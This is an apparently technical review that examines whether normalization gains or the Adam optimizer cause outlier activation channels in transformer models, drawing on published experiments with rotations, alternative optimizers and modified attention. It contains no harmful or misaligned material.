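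Without the gain, the vector had milder outliers and could be rounded more accurately. After the 12 attention layers, vectors rounded to 6 bits had cosine similarities to the originals of 93.3% to 98.6% with the gain and 98.7% to 99.4% without it. Moving the gains into the weights barely affected how accurately the weights could be rounded. Their similarity after rounding was 99.95% before the change and at least 99.90% after it, because the weight matrices have no matching outliers for the gains to enlarge.

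Wei and colleagues then measured RoBERTa's accuracy with 6-bit weights and activations. The table also includes their second method, which cuts off extreme values at a threshold.

| Task | Full precision | 6 bits | 6 bits, gain moved | 6 bits, extremes cut off | 6 bits, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 87.8% | 34.9% | 53.5% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.7% | 62.1% | 78.6% | 79.7% | 86.8% |
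| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 91.6% | 74.4% | 85.3% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 95.2% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 91.6% | 92.2% |

Moving the gain raised accuracy by 8 to 19 points on these tasks, but accuracy stayed well below that of the full-precision model. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, the score was 0 with or without the change. We can't infer from these results how much of the stream's outliers remains without the gain, because RoBERTa also has outliers elsewhere. In the copy fine-tuned on MNLI, the ten vectors that rounding distorted most were all outputs of the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward layers, and no gain acts on those outputs.

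BERT could not produce an output of −60 if all its normalization gains were 1. After centring and division, no entry of a vector with 768 channels can exceed $\sqrt{767} \approx 27.7$ in magnitude, and an entry reaches that limit only when all the others are equal. An output of −60 with a bias between 0 and 3 therefore requires a gain of at least 2.2, and probably much more.

But under the same limit, BERT could also have outliers without large gains. If every gain were 1, one channel could still hold a value above 20 while the others stayed below 1. Wei and colleagues still saw milder outliers after removing the gain, which suggests that part of the effect arises elsewhere. However, moving the gain doesn't change the input to the next normalization, because the network restores the gain on the bypass. The remaining outliers may therefore come from gains in earlier layers or from something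 other than gains, and changing a trained model can't separate these two possibilities.

A finished model also doesn't show whether a channel grew because its gain was large, or its gain grew because the channel had become useful for some other reason. Every gain starts at 1, so something in training has to favour a few channels before their gains can stand out.

### Why the argument is weaker for GPT and LLaMA

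The compounding described above can't happen in a pre-norm model, because each gain multiplies only the copy of the residual stream that a layer reads. A channel in the stream itself can become large only through what the layers write to it.

Kovaleva and colleagues found an effect similar to BERT's in GPT-2, the only pre-norm model they studied. The effect appears in the output of the feed-forward part's output matrix. Each layer ends with this matrix and has no normalization after it, so a gain can't be the direct cause.

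However, gains can produce outliers in the normalized copy of the residual stream that a layer reads, which is where Dettmers and colleagues measured outliers. Gains might therefore explain some published measurements of GPT-type models but not the outliers in the residual stream itself.

There is also an indirect route, through training. Let $u_i = \gamma_i \hat{x}_i$ be the value that a layer reads from channel $i$, leaving out the bias, and let $L$ be the training loss. The chain rule gives, for each token,

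$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_i} = \gamma_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}, \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma_i} = \sum_{\text{tokens}} \hat{x}_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}.$$

In the first equation, a large gain increases the gradient that flows back to channel $i$, and therefore the gradients of all earlier weights that write to this channel. In the second, a large value in the channel increases the gradient of its gain. Under plain gradient descent, the gain and the channel's values would therefore each change faster when the other is large. This feedback could in principle turn a small random difference between channels into an outlier, though the equations don't guarantee that the changes go towards larger values.

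Adam should weaken this loop. It divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so a constant factor such as $\gamma_i$ largely cancels. The indirect route is possible but speculative, and training experiments would have to test whether pre-norm models need it.

### Training without per-channel gains

If gains cause the outliers, models trained without them should have none. Two groups tested this while keeping Adam or its close variant AdamW as the optimizer.

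Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 channels in its residual stream. With ordinary LayerNorm, a typical layer had 20 to 60 channels whose magnitude exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each, a much looser criterion than that of Dettmers and colleagues. Elhage and colleagues then trained the model with a single-scale norm, which has one learned multiplier for all channels. Values in the stream were about as heavy-tailed as before or slightly more so. They concluded that LayerNorm's coordinate dependence does not cause the outliers.

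Unlike the RoBERTa without position embeddings, the model with the new norm performed as well as the original, so the comparison is fair. It also probably concerns persistent outlier dimensions, not just massive activations at the first token. Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis of individual token vectors, which cannot exceed about 1,280 in a model with 1,280 channels. One extreme token in a 1,024-token text could therefore raise the average by at most about 1.25, but they describe the distribution as wildly non-Gaussian.

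He et al. tested removing the learned multiplier altogether. They trained models of about 130 million parameters, with 6 layers and 768 channels, to predict the next token of computer code. They trained each model on roughly 330 million tokens, which is very little by current standards. They compared pre-norm models with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and an RMSNorm without learned parameters. They also left out the usual normalization before the unembedding, so the parameter-free model had no per-channel gain anywhere.

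All the pre-norm models developed outliers, and the one with parameter-free normalization had the highest kurtosis. Subtracting the mean from the vectors before measuring made no qualitative difference. The parameter-free model's kurtosis may have been highest because a gain below 1 can also shrink a channel in the copy that a layer reads, so a model without gains has one fewer way to control a large channel. The exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight, though, because kurtosis can rise and fall during training.

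These kurtosis values are also harder to interpret than those of Elhage and colleagues, because a few extreme tokens can dominate the per-channel kurtosis. The texts were only 128 tokens long, which gives the first token even more influence. The experiment's other measure, the max-median ratio, has the same problem because its maximum was taken over the batch. Some of the outliers in the parameter-free model may therefore be massive activations. The two experiments are more convincing together than separately, because one removes every learned gain and the other uses a measure that rare tokens can hardly affect.

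He and colleagues also found outliers in post-norm models, so the phenomenon doesn't depend on where the normalization is placed. But this doesn't show whether gains cause the outliers in those models. The post-norm model they discuss by name uses ordinary LayerNorm, which has gains, and the result for the parameter-free norm comes from a pre-norm model.

### What is left of the explanation

Outlier dimensions can develop without per-channel gains, as they did in models of 130 and 200 million parameters. The rotation argument applies to these models throughout the forward pass, so whatever aligned their outliers with the coordinates must have come from the training procedure.

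This does not prove that gains don't cause outliers in models that have them, because an effect can have more than one sufficient cause. But if gains contributed much to the outliers of pre-norm models, removing the gains should have made the tails lighter, and it did not in either experiment. He and colleagues did sharply reduce the outliers by removing normalization altogether, but this also removes the division by the vector's size, so it isn't evidence that the gains in particular caused the outliers.

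In BERT, by contrast, the gains act on the residual stream itself. Neither Elhage and colleagues nor He and colleagues retrained the original BERT or RoBERTa, which differ from their models in both the training task and the position of the norm. A direct test would be to pre-train BERT with every gain fixed at 1 and look for channels that are large relative to the others for most tokens. If such channels still appeared, the gains in the published BERT would be amplifying outliers that start elsewhere. If they did not, the gains would be a cause of outliers in post-norm models, even though outliers can form without them in pre-norm models.

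The claim that normalization gains amplify outliers is well supported, and not only in BERT. *HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces an outlier in the key vectors of Qwen3-8B's first layer, outside the residual stream, to a learned gain of about 34. Division by a small root-mean-square value and multiplication by this gain together turn an ordinary value of 1.08 into about 155.

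## The case that Adam causes the outliers

Models without per-channel gains still develop outliers when trained with Adam or AdamW, so the optimizer is the main suspected cause. Adam keeps separate statistics for every weight and uses them to scale that weight's step. The matrices that read from and write to the residual stream have one row or column per channel, so scaling each entry separately treats the channels differently from other directions in the stream.

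### Adam's step depends on the axes

For a weight $w$ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, Adam computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},\qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient and $v_t$ is a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, and the hatted versions correct for this. The constant $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

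At Adam's first step, the corrected averages are $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so the weight changes by $-\eta\,g_1/(|g_1|+\varepsilon)$, which is almost exactly $-\eta$ times the sign of the gradient. A weight with gradient 1 therefore moves about as far as a weight with gradient 0.001. In later steps, the consistency of the gradient's sign matters more than the gradient's size, so a tiny gradient that never changes sign keeps producing full-sized updates, while a large one that flips sign every time produces almost no movement.

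Suppose two weights have gradient $(1, 0.1)$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which only multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, moves them along $-(1, 0.1)$. Adam's first step goes along $-(1, 1)$. In axes turned by 45 degrees, which point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the same gradient has entries of about 0.78 and 0.64. Both are positive, so Adam again takes equal steps along both axes. But $(1,1)+(1,-1)=(2,0)$, so in the original axes the weights have moved along $-(1,0)$. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the starting point and the loss are the same. SGD moves along $-(1, 0.1)$ in both cases, and is therefore rotation-equivariant. Momentum doesn't change this, because it is only a weighted sum of past gradients.

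*Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves from Adam's first step that reordering the axes and flipping their signs are the only changes of axes that leave Adam's behaviour unchanged. If the gradient has a single non-zero entry, that step has length $\eta$, ignoring $\varepsilon$. If the same gradient has $k$ non-zero entries in the new axes, Adam moves by $\eta$ along each of them, and the step has length $\eta\sqrt{k}$. The two steps can agree only if $k=1$. If $k=1$ for every original axis, the new axes are the old ones up to order and sign.

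This dependence on the axes changes what a transformer learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. In one model of each pair, Singh rotated each attention head's query and key matrices together, which leaves the attention scores unchanged, so both models started out computing the same function. With SGD, they continued to compute the same function up to numerical noise. With Adam, their outputs differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair whose initial weights differed by a perturbation of $10^{-7}$. By the end of training, the products of the query and key matrices, which the rotation doesn't affect, differed by 56%.

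Singh also tested scalar-Adam, a version of Adam that replaces the separate values of $v_t$ with one average for all weights. Pairs trained with scalar-Adam stayed together, as they did with SGD. So an optimizer can adapt its step size and still be rotation-equivariant if all weights share the same scale. However, Singh was studying the rank of the learned matrices, and the rotations acted inside the attention heads, not on the residual stream. The experiment shows that Adam breaks a symmetry of the transformer, but it doesn't show that this causes outliers.

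### Training in rotated axes

Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by elimination. After finding outliers in a model without per-channel gains, they considered finite precision, an explanation suggested by Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so a small number can vanish when added to a large one. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values just below 1,000 are 4 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. A large component spread over all channels could erase small values in every channel, but one confined to a single channel would do little damage. Training might therefore favour outliers that line up with single channels.

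If numerical precision explained the outliers, rotating a trained model should hurt it, but the rotation hardly affected the loss. Precision could still matter during training, because gradients also vary over many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one model, every layer applied the same rotation when writing to the residual stream and undid it when reading. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation.

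In the model with the shared rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. By itself this proves very little, because a random rotation gives almost any vector a kurtosis near 3. It is more informative to undo the rotation and measure the stream in the axes where the layers compute. In those axes, the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model.

That result is expected if precision doesn't matter. With a single-scale norm, the shared rotation cancels each time a layer reads the stream, so the layers receive the same inputs and the weights get the same gradients as in an unrotated model. Adam then takes the same steps, apart from rounding errors, so the experiment tests the effect of rounding alone. If outliers arose from rounding when layers add to the stream, they should line up with the channels in which the computer stores the stream. Instead they lined up with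 the axes of the weights. Elhage and colleagues regard this as strong evidence against the precision hypothesis, though they don't call it conclusive. Rounding inside the layers, for example in the gradients of the weights, could still favour the weights' axes.

The independent rotations are better evidence about the optimizer, because no change of basis in the stream can undo them. Adam still scales each stored weight separately, but each layer's axes are now unrelated to the next layer's. The model can still represent the same functions. If the optimizer were rotation-equivariant and the initial weights Gaussian, the rotations would not systematically change training. Yet the heavy tails largely disappeared. The stream's kurtosis was again almost exactly 3, and this time the vectors entering the feed-forward layers, measured in each layer's own axes, had only small tails, mostly in the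 early layers. Large outliers evidently need many layers that share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a single layer has only a slight effect and that the layers establish the outliers together.

Their kurtosis measurements concern alignment, not size, so the stream could still contain one very large component that pointed along nobody's axes.

Both rotated models reached the same loss as the ordinary one within about a billion tokens, up to noise. Aligned outliers therefore seem to be a side effect of training that the model doesn't need. This appears to conflict with *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025), which found that Adam trains transformers worse when the parameter space is randomly rotated. But parameters can be rotated in different ways. Elhage and colleagues mixed only the channels of the stream, whereas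 a rotation of the whole parameter space also mixes weights from different layers, neurons and vocabulary items. Those weights can have gradients of very different sizes, and Adam's separate scaling may be useful mainly for them.

Elhage and colleagues blame Adam only provisionally. Adam is the strongest remaining coordinate-dependent operation they know of, but they write that they "cannot claim to have conclusively put the blame on Adam", since an unidentified mechanism could also be at work.

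### Replacing Adam with SGD

A more direct test is to train the same model with a rotation-equivariant optimizer. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus did this with a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 during training, and a few channels clearly stood out. With SGD with momentum, it stayed near 0 throughout. They trained the SGD model for about 16 times as many steps, until it reached the same loss, so a difference in loss doesn't explain why it lacked outliers. They concluded that Adam is the primary cause of outlier channels.

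Symmetry alone predicts a result close to this. Suppose that the initial weights are Gaussian, the norm treats all directions alike and the optimizer is rotation-equivariant. A rotated copy of the initial weights is then as likely as the original, and training turns it into a rotated copy of the same final model. Every orientation of the trained model's residual stream is therefore equally likely, so the expected kurtosis is close to 3 whatever the model has learned and however large the optimizer's steps were. Real models depart from these conditions, for example through rounding errors, but the SGD run is evidence that these departures don't produce outliers by themselves.

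The comparison may be unfair for one of these departures, the per-channel gains, because SGD differs from Adam in how far it moves the weights as well as in its equivariance. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, define a weight's effective learning rate as the factor that multiplies its averaged gradient. For SGD this is the learning rate itself, while for Adam it is $\eta/(\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon)$. In a LLaMA-style model with 130 million parameters, Adam's average effective rates ranged from about 100 to 10,000 for most of training, although its nominal rate was 0.003. SGD became unstable at learning rates above 0.5. If SGD hardly moves the gains from their initial value of 1, a model trained with it can't show whether gains can create outliers without Adam.

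Glentis and colleagues traced SGD's instability to occasional spikes in the gradients of whole layers and to the unembedding matrix, where the gradients for frequent tokens are far larger than those for rare ones. They capped the size of each layer's update and, in the unembedding matrix, the size of each token's averaged gradient. With these limits, SGD remained stable at learning rates of 100 to 300 and came close to Adam's loss. The last column of the table gives the distance between the initial and final weights.

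| Model | Optimizer | Learning rate | Validation loss | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | Adam | 0.003 | 3.11 | 13,000 |
| 130M | SGD | 0.5 | 5.07 | 340 |
| 130M | SGD with caps | 100 | 3.24 | 3,900 |
| 1B | Adam | 0.002 | 2.51 | 720,000 |
| 1B | SGD | 0.5 | 3.95 | 6,200 |
| 1B | SGD with caps | 300 | 2.60 | 130,000 |

The capped version is a better control for studying outliers than ordinary SGD. Both caps depend only on the length of a vector or matrix, so the optimizer remains equivariant to rotations of the residual stream. It moves the weights 10 to 20 times as far as ordinary SGD, though still only a fifth to a third as far as Adam. Glentis and colleagues studied the loss rather than outliers, but someone could repeat their runs with per-channel gains and with a single-scale norm, and compare the kurtosis of the two residual streams. If outliers appeared only with the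 gains, that would show that gains can align large values without Adam.

Small batches offer another way to train with SGD. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that a 160-million-parameter model learns as well with SGD as with Adam from the same number of tokens, given small enough batches and suitable momentum and gradient clipping. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found that methods using only the sign of the gradient also come much closer to Adam than SGD does. But they would be a poor control here, because taking the sign of each entry depends on the axes, just as Adam's first step does.

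He et al. compared the optimizers on an easier task, where SGD learns as fast as Adam. They trained a six-layer residual network without attention to classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Adam always produced higher kurtosis, which peaked around 40 in individual layers. With SGD and pre-norm layers, kurtosis fell during training. Matching the learning speeds makes the comparison fairer, but outliers are much weaker in this network and task than in language models.

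### Learning rate, epsilon and a change of axes

If Adam's separate scaling of each parameter's updates causes the outliers, weakening it should reduce them. He et al. tested this while training pre-norm language models. Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced the outliers without slowing convergence. Increasing Adam's $\varepsilon$ also reduced them.

The effect of $\varepsilon$ follows from the update formula. When $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v_t}$ for all weights, it dominates the denominator, so Adam becomes SGD with momentum and a learning rate of $\eta/\varepsilon$. The effective rates that Glentis and colleagues measured imply typical denominators between about $3\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$. If gradients are similar in other models of this size, the default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ has little effect, while $10^{-5}$ exceeds many of the denominators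 and makes Adam's scaling much more uniform. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the SGD learning rate $\eta/\varepsilon$ would be 100, which is within the range that Glentis and colleagues reached with their caps.

But a larger $\varepsilon$ also shortens the steps, so these experiments can't fully separate the effect of uniform scaling from the effect of shorter steps. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned considerably more slowly.

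Changing the axes of the optimizer separates the two effects better. Shampoo and SOAP are optimizers that adapt to the shape of the gradient of a whole weight matrix. For a gradient matrix $G$, they keep running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$ and compute the eigenvectors of each, which we can collect in the matrices $Q_L$ and $Q_R$. SOAP then forms the rotated gradient

$$G' = Q_L^\top\,G\,Q_R,$$

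applies Adam's update to each entry of $G'$, and rotates the result back. Shampoo is closely related to doing the same with AdaFactor, a relative of Adam that stores less information. The scaling is still separate for each coordinate, but the coordinates now come from the gradients and not from the way the computer stores the weights. If someone rotates the residual stream, the eigenvectors rotate with it, and the optimizer takes the same step in the new axes.

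He and colleagues compared AdamW and AdaFactor with their rotated versions, SOAP and Shampoo, in a 130-million-parameter model whose normalization had no gains. AdamW and AdaFactor produced large outliers, and the rotated versions produced far smaller ones. The result held for several batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. SOAP and Shampoo, unlike SGD, learned faster per step than the ordinary versions, so undertraining can't explain their smaller outliers. The comparison is the strongest published evidence that the outliers depend on the axes of Adam's scaling, and not on adaptive steps in general.

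In a second series of runs, He and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, changing the settings one after another. The table gives the per-channel kurtosis, averaged over layers. It covers an ordinary pre-norm model, one with gated attention (a design meant to reduce outliers), and one in which they removed the usual normalization layers and stabilized training by other means.

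| Setting | Pre-norm, perplexity | Pre-norm, kurtosis | Gated attention, kurtosis | Without the usual norms, kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, original settings | 16.00 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Dropout removed | 15.53 | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 15.40 | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| $\varepsilon$ raised from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 15.19 | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
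| SOAP in place of AdamW, $\varepsilon$ back at $10^{-8}$ | 14.80 | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

In the pre-norm model, kurtosis changed as the Adam explanation predicts. A higher learning rate increased it, a larger $\varepsilon$ lowered it by about a third, and SOAP lowered it to a twelfth of its value under AdamW with the same $\varepsilon$. The other designs fit the explanation less well. With gated attention, the higher learning rate made no difference, and SOAP lowered kurtosis no more than a larger $\varepsilon$ did. In two of the three designs, removing dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, changed kurtosis more than raising the learning rate did, although dropout has no direct connection with the optimizer's axes.

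The last column also shows that Adam isn't sufficient for large outliers. Without the usual normalization layers, kurtosis never exceeded 12 under AdamW, less than half the lowest value for AdamW with pre-norm. He and colleagues therefore attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between pre-norm layers and separate scaling for each weight. Qiu and colleagues report much smaller activations after changing only the architecture, with Adam and standard training recipes. The data matter too. A pre-norm vision transformer that He and colleagues trained with AdamW peaked at an average kurtosis of about 20, which then fell sharply. A language model with a similar architecture and the same optimizer would have reached much higher values.

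### What the optimizer changes is mostly alignment

He and colleagues derive an identity that helps to tell whether SOAP shrinks the large component or only turns it away from the axes. Let $X$ be a matrix of activations with $n$ tokens as rows and $d$ channels as columns, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\cdot\text{Kurt}(X) \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2 \;=\; \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^\top\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2,$$

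where $i$ and $j$ run over channels and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ over tokens. The right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another, and is largest when all of them are identical. Rotating the stream leaves it unchanged, because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$. On the left, the same total divides into two parts, the per-channel kurtosis and the correlations between different channels. When all tokens share a large component, the right side is large. If that component lies along one axis, the kurtosis accounts for most of the total, and if it points in a random direction, the correlations do.

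In the comparison of the four optimizers, models trained with SOAP and Shampoo had more similar token vectors than those trained with AdamW and AdaFactor, but lower kurtosis. Correlations between channels made up nearly all of the total under SOAP and Shampoo, while kurtosis made up a noticeable part of it under AdamW and AdaFactor. This suggests that token vectors come to share a large component under all four optimizers, and that the optimizer mainly determines whether this component is concentrated in single channels.

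At least part of the outliers' size therefore needs another explanation. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to quantize, describes the extreme magnitudes themselves as preventable artefacts of AdamW, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Size and alignment aren't completely independent, since the learning rate could affect both. The identity also measures similarity between tokens relative to their average size, not the absolute size of any component. But there is no sign here that changing Adam's axes removes the shared component.

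### The missing mechanism

Adam's steps depend on the axes, but this doesn't explain why large values collect in a few channels. From Adam's first step alone, one would expect the opposite. In the example with two weights, Adam turned the direction $(1, 0.1)$, which lies near an axis, into the diagonal $(1,1)$. For a matrix that writes to the stream, the first step changes all entries by nearly the same amount, which spreads the change evenly over the channels. A vector whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, in equal numbers, has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value.

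*Sliding Networks* (2026) analyses a case simple enough to solve exactly. The network has no layers, only a vector $w$ that plays the part of the residual stream and a vector $a$ that reads it, and it should learn to output 1 from

$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i w_i.$$

All entries start as independent standard Gaussian numbers. In a wide network, Adam's first step changes $w_i$ to $w_i + \eta\,a_i/(|a_i|+e)$, where $e$ is a rescaled version of $\varepsilon$. Gradient descent would add a multiple of $a_i$, which would leave the stream Gaussian. Adam's step doesn't, so the paper concludes that Adam can destroy the stream's Gaussian distribution in one step.

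However, the departure is in the wrong direction for outliers. With $e=0$, each entry moves by exactly $\eta$ up or down. The variance becomes $1+\eta^2$ and the fourth moment $3+6\eta^2+\eta^4$, so the kurtosis is

$$\frac{3+6\eta^2+\eta^4}{(1+\eta^2)^2} \;=\; 3-\frac{2\eta^4}{(1+\eta^2)^2}.$$

This is below 3 for every learning rate and equals 2.5 when $\eta=1$. Adam has made the axes special, but the tails have become lighter. Heavy tails must come from the effects of many steps, interactions between layers, or both.

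He and colleagues looked at many steps by splitting each change in the fourth moment into powers of the learning rate. For a single activation $x$ that changes by $\delta$,

$$(x+\delta)^4 - x^4 = 4x^3\delta + 6x^2\delta^2 + 4x\delta^3 + \delta^4.$$

Since $\delta$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate, the first term scales linearly with the learning rate and the second quadratically. The linear term can be positive or negative, while the quadratic term is never negative and is largest where $x$ is already large. In a pre-norm model trained by Adam without momentum, the quadratic terms drove the growth of the fourth moment. A lower learning rate, a larger $\varepsilon$ and SOAP all made these terms smaller, which gives the separate observations about the optimizer a common explanation.

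There are two problems with treating this as the mechanism. First, Adam normally runs with momentum, and when He and colleagues turned momentum on, the linear terms dominated instead. This may partly be due to how the terms are counted. If two successive changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ point the same way, their product is quadratic in the learning rate, but a step-by-step calculation counts it as a linear term of the second step, because $\delta_1$ is already part of $x$. Second, and more importantly, a growing fourth moment doesn't imply a growing kurtosis. If random changes add the same amount to the mean square of every channel, the fourth moment rises, but the channels become more equal and the per-channel kurtosis falls. The changes must be larger or more persistent in channels that are already large to produce outliers, and the breakdown doesn't explain why Adam's would be.

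*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) compares the optimizers directly. Its bound for a single small step implies that expected kurtosis grows no more under SOAP than under an optimizer that scales each coordinate separately. It attributes this to SOAP's rotation spreading the change over several channels. This agrees with the experiments of He and colleagues, but a bound on the difference between two optimizers doesn't identify the channels where Adam's changes accumulate or explain why there are so few.

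A complete account would probably start with small random differences between channels. For example, a very frequent word might start with an extreme embedding value in one channel. That would shift the channel's average over the whole text, so the weights that read the channel would receive gradients with a more consistent sign. Adam takes larger steps when gradients are consistent, and other layers could then learn to write to the same channel. This would fit Elhage and colleagues' finding that shared axes are needed, and the correlation between outliers and word frequency in BERT. But it is only a conjecture, and similar feedback could occur under SGD along a direction that isn't an axis.

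Caples acknowledges the same gap, writing that Adam's separate statistics "somehow" cause features to align with the axes. He also expects that a model trained first with Adam and then with SGD would keep its outliers, because SGD neither favours nor opposes alignment. If he is right, the choice of optimizer matters most while the outliers are forming, and researchers looking for the mechanism should track the channels that become outliers from the first steps of training.

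## Experiments that change the gains and the optimizer together

Models without per-channel gains still develop outliers under Adam, so gains aren't necessary for outliers, but they might be enough to cause them even with an optimizer that treats all axes alike. Two studies tested this by changing both the gains and the optimizer. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran Adam in randomly rotated axes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used Muon, which is rotation-equivariant for weight matrices. In both studies, models that kept their per-channel gains still had large outliers.

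### Adam in random axes

Kaul and colleagues call their optimizer OrthoAdam. For each parameter, with its numbers written as a vector $\theta$, it draws one random orthogonal matrix $Q$ before training and keeps it fixed. At every step it rotates the gradient $g$, runs Adam on the result and rotates the update back:

$$\bar g = Qg,\qquad \bar s = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon},\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,Q^\top \bar s.$$

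Here $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are Adam's corrected running averages, computed from $\bar g$ and its square instead of from $g$.

Using OrthoAdam is equivalent to storing the weights in rotated axes and training them with ordinary Adam. If $\varphi = Q\theta$, a gradient $g$ with respect to $\theta$ becomes $Qg$ with respect to $\varphi$, so OrthoAdam on $\theta$ takes the same steps as Adam on $\varphi$. Elhage and colleagues did something very similar in their model with independent rotations, but they built the rotations into the network and mixed only the channels of the residual stream.

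OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, those of $Q$, but they are random and differ between weight matrices, so the layers share no axes along which they could build up an outlier together. A fully general $Q$ for a weight matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns would have about 350 billion entries, so an implementation has to use a restricted rotation, such as one that mixes only rows or blocks of entries.

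### An attention function that can ignore everything

Kaul and colleagues also changed the attention function. Ordinary attention uses softmax, which turns a query's scores into weights that sum to 1, so a head must assign all of its attention even when no token is relevant. In a GPT-type model, the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. To test this reasoning, the researchers let the first ten tokens attend to one another in both directions. Most of the attention still went to a single token, the fifth instead of the first.

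Their replacement, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The weights can now sum to less than 1. The added 1 acts like an extra token with a score of 0 for every query that contributes nothing to the output. If four tokens each have a score of −5 for a query and there are no other tokens, softmax gives the four 100% of the attention in total, while softmax-1 gives them less than 3%.

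Two GPT-2 models differed only in whether they used softmax or softmax-1. The first token received the most attention in 53% of query-head combinations with softmax and in 2% with softmax-1. Its share of total attention fell from 46% to 4%. GPT-OSS's learned sink serves the same purpose as softmax-1.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Kaul and colleagues then trained GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters and 768 channels on 5 billion tokens of web text, varying the norm, the optimizer and the attention function. The table gives the per-token kurtosis of the residual stream, averaged over layers. A Gaussian vector has a kurtosis of 3. The two SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. All the models in the table lack biases in their linear layers.

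| Norm | Optimizer | Attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Adam | softmax | 26.9 | 263.7 |
| LayerNorm | Adam | softmax-1 | 26.5 | 244.7 |
| RMSNorm, per-channel gains | Adam | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230.4 |
| RMSNorm, single scale | Adam | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSNorm, single scale | RMSProp | softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| RMSNorm, single scale | SGD with momentum | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
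| RMSNorm, single scale | SGD | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| RMSNorm, single scale | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm, single scale | OrthoAdam | softmax | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| RMSNorm, per-channel gains | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| LayerNorm | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188.4 |

Under Adam, replacing the per-channel gains with a single scale lowered kurtosis by 39%. Neither Elhage et al. nor He et al. had seen such an improvement. The difference may be noise, since each row gives only one value and no spread between seeds, but it leaves open the possibility that gains contribute to outliers in pre-norm models trained with Adam.

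The middle rows show that the part of Adam that matters most is its scaling of updates by the running average of the squared gradient. RMSProp keeps this scaling but doesn't average the gradient itself, and its kurtosis was 70.5. SGD with momentum, which lacks the scaling, had a kurtosis of only 5.0. It also reached the lowest perplexity in the table, so undertraining can't explain its lack of outliers.

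With a single-scale norm and softmax-1, OrthoAdam brought kurtosis down to the Gaussian value with almost no increase in perplexity. But with per-channel gains, kurtosis rose to 380.9, higher than under Adam. The second result is close to the control missing from the SGD experiments, a model with gains and an optimizer that isn't biased toward the stored axes. It suggests that gains can align large values with single channels even when Adam's axes can't.

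Outliers persist with a single-scale norm, which shows that they can arise without gains. Kaul and colleagues argued from this that normalization is not the cause, but their own table contains evidence that gains are sufficient to produce outliers.

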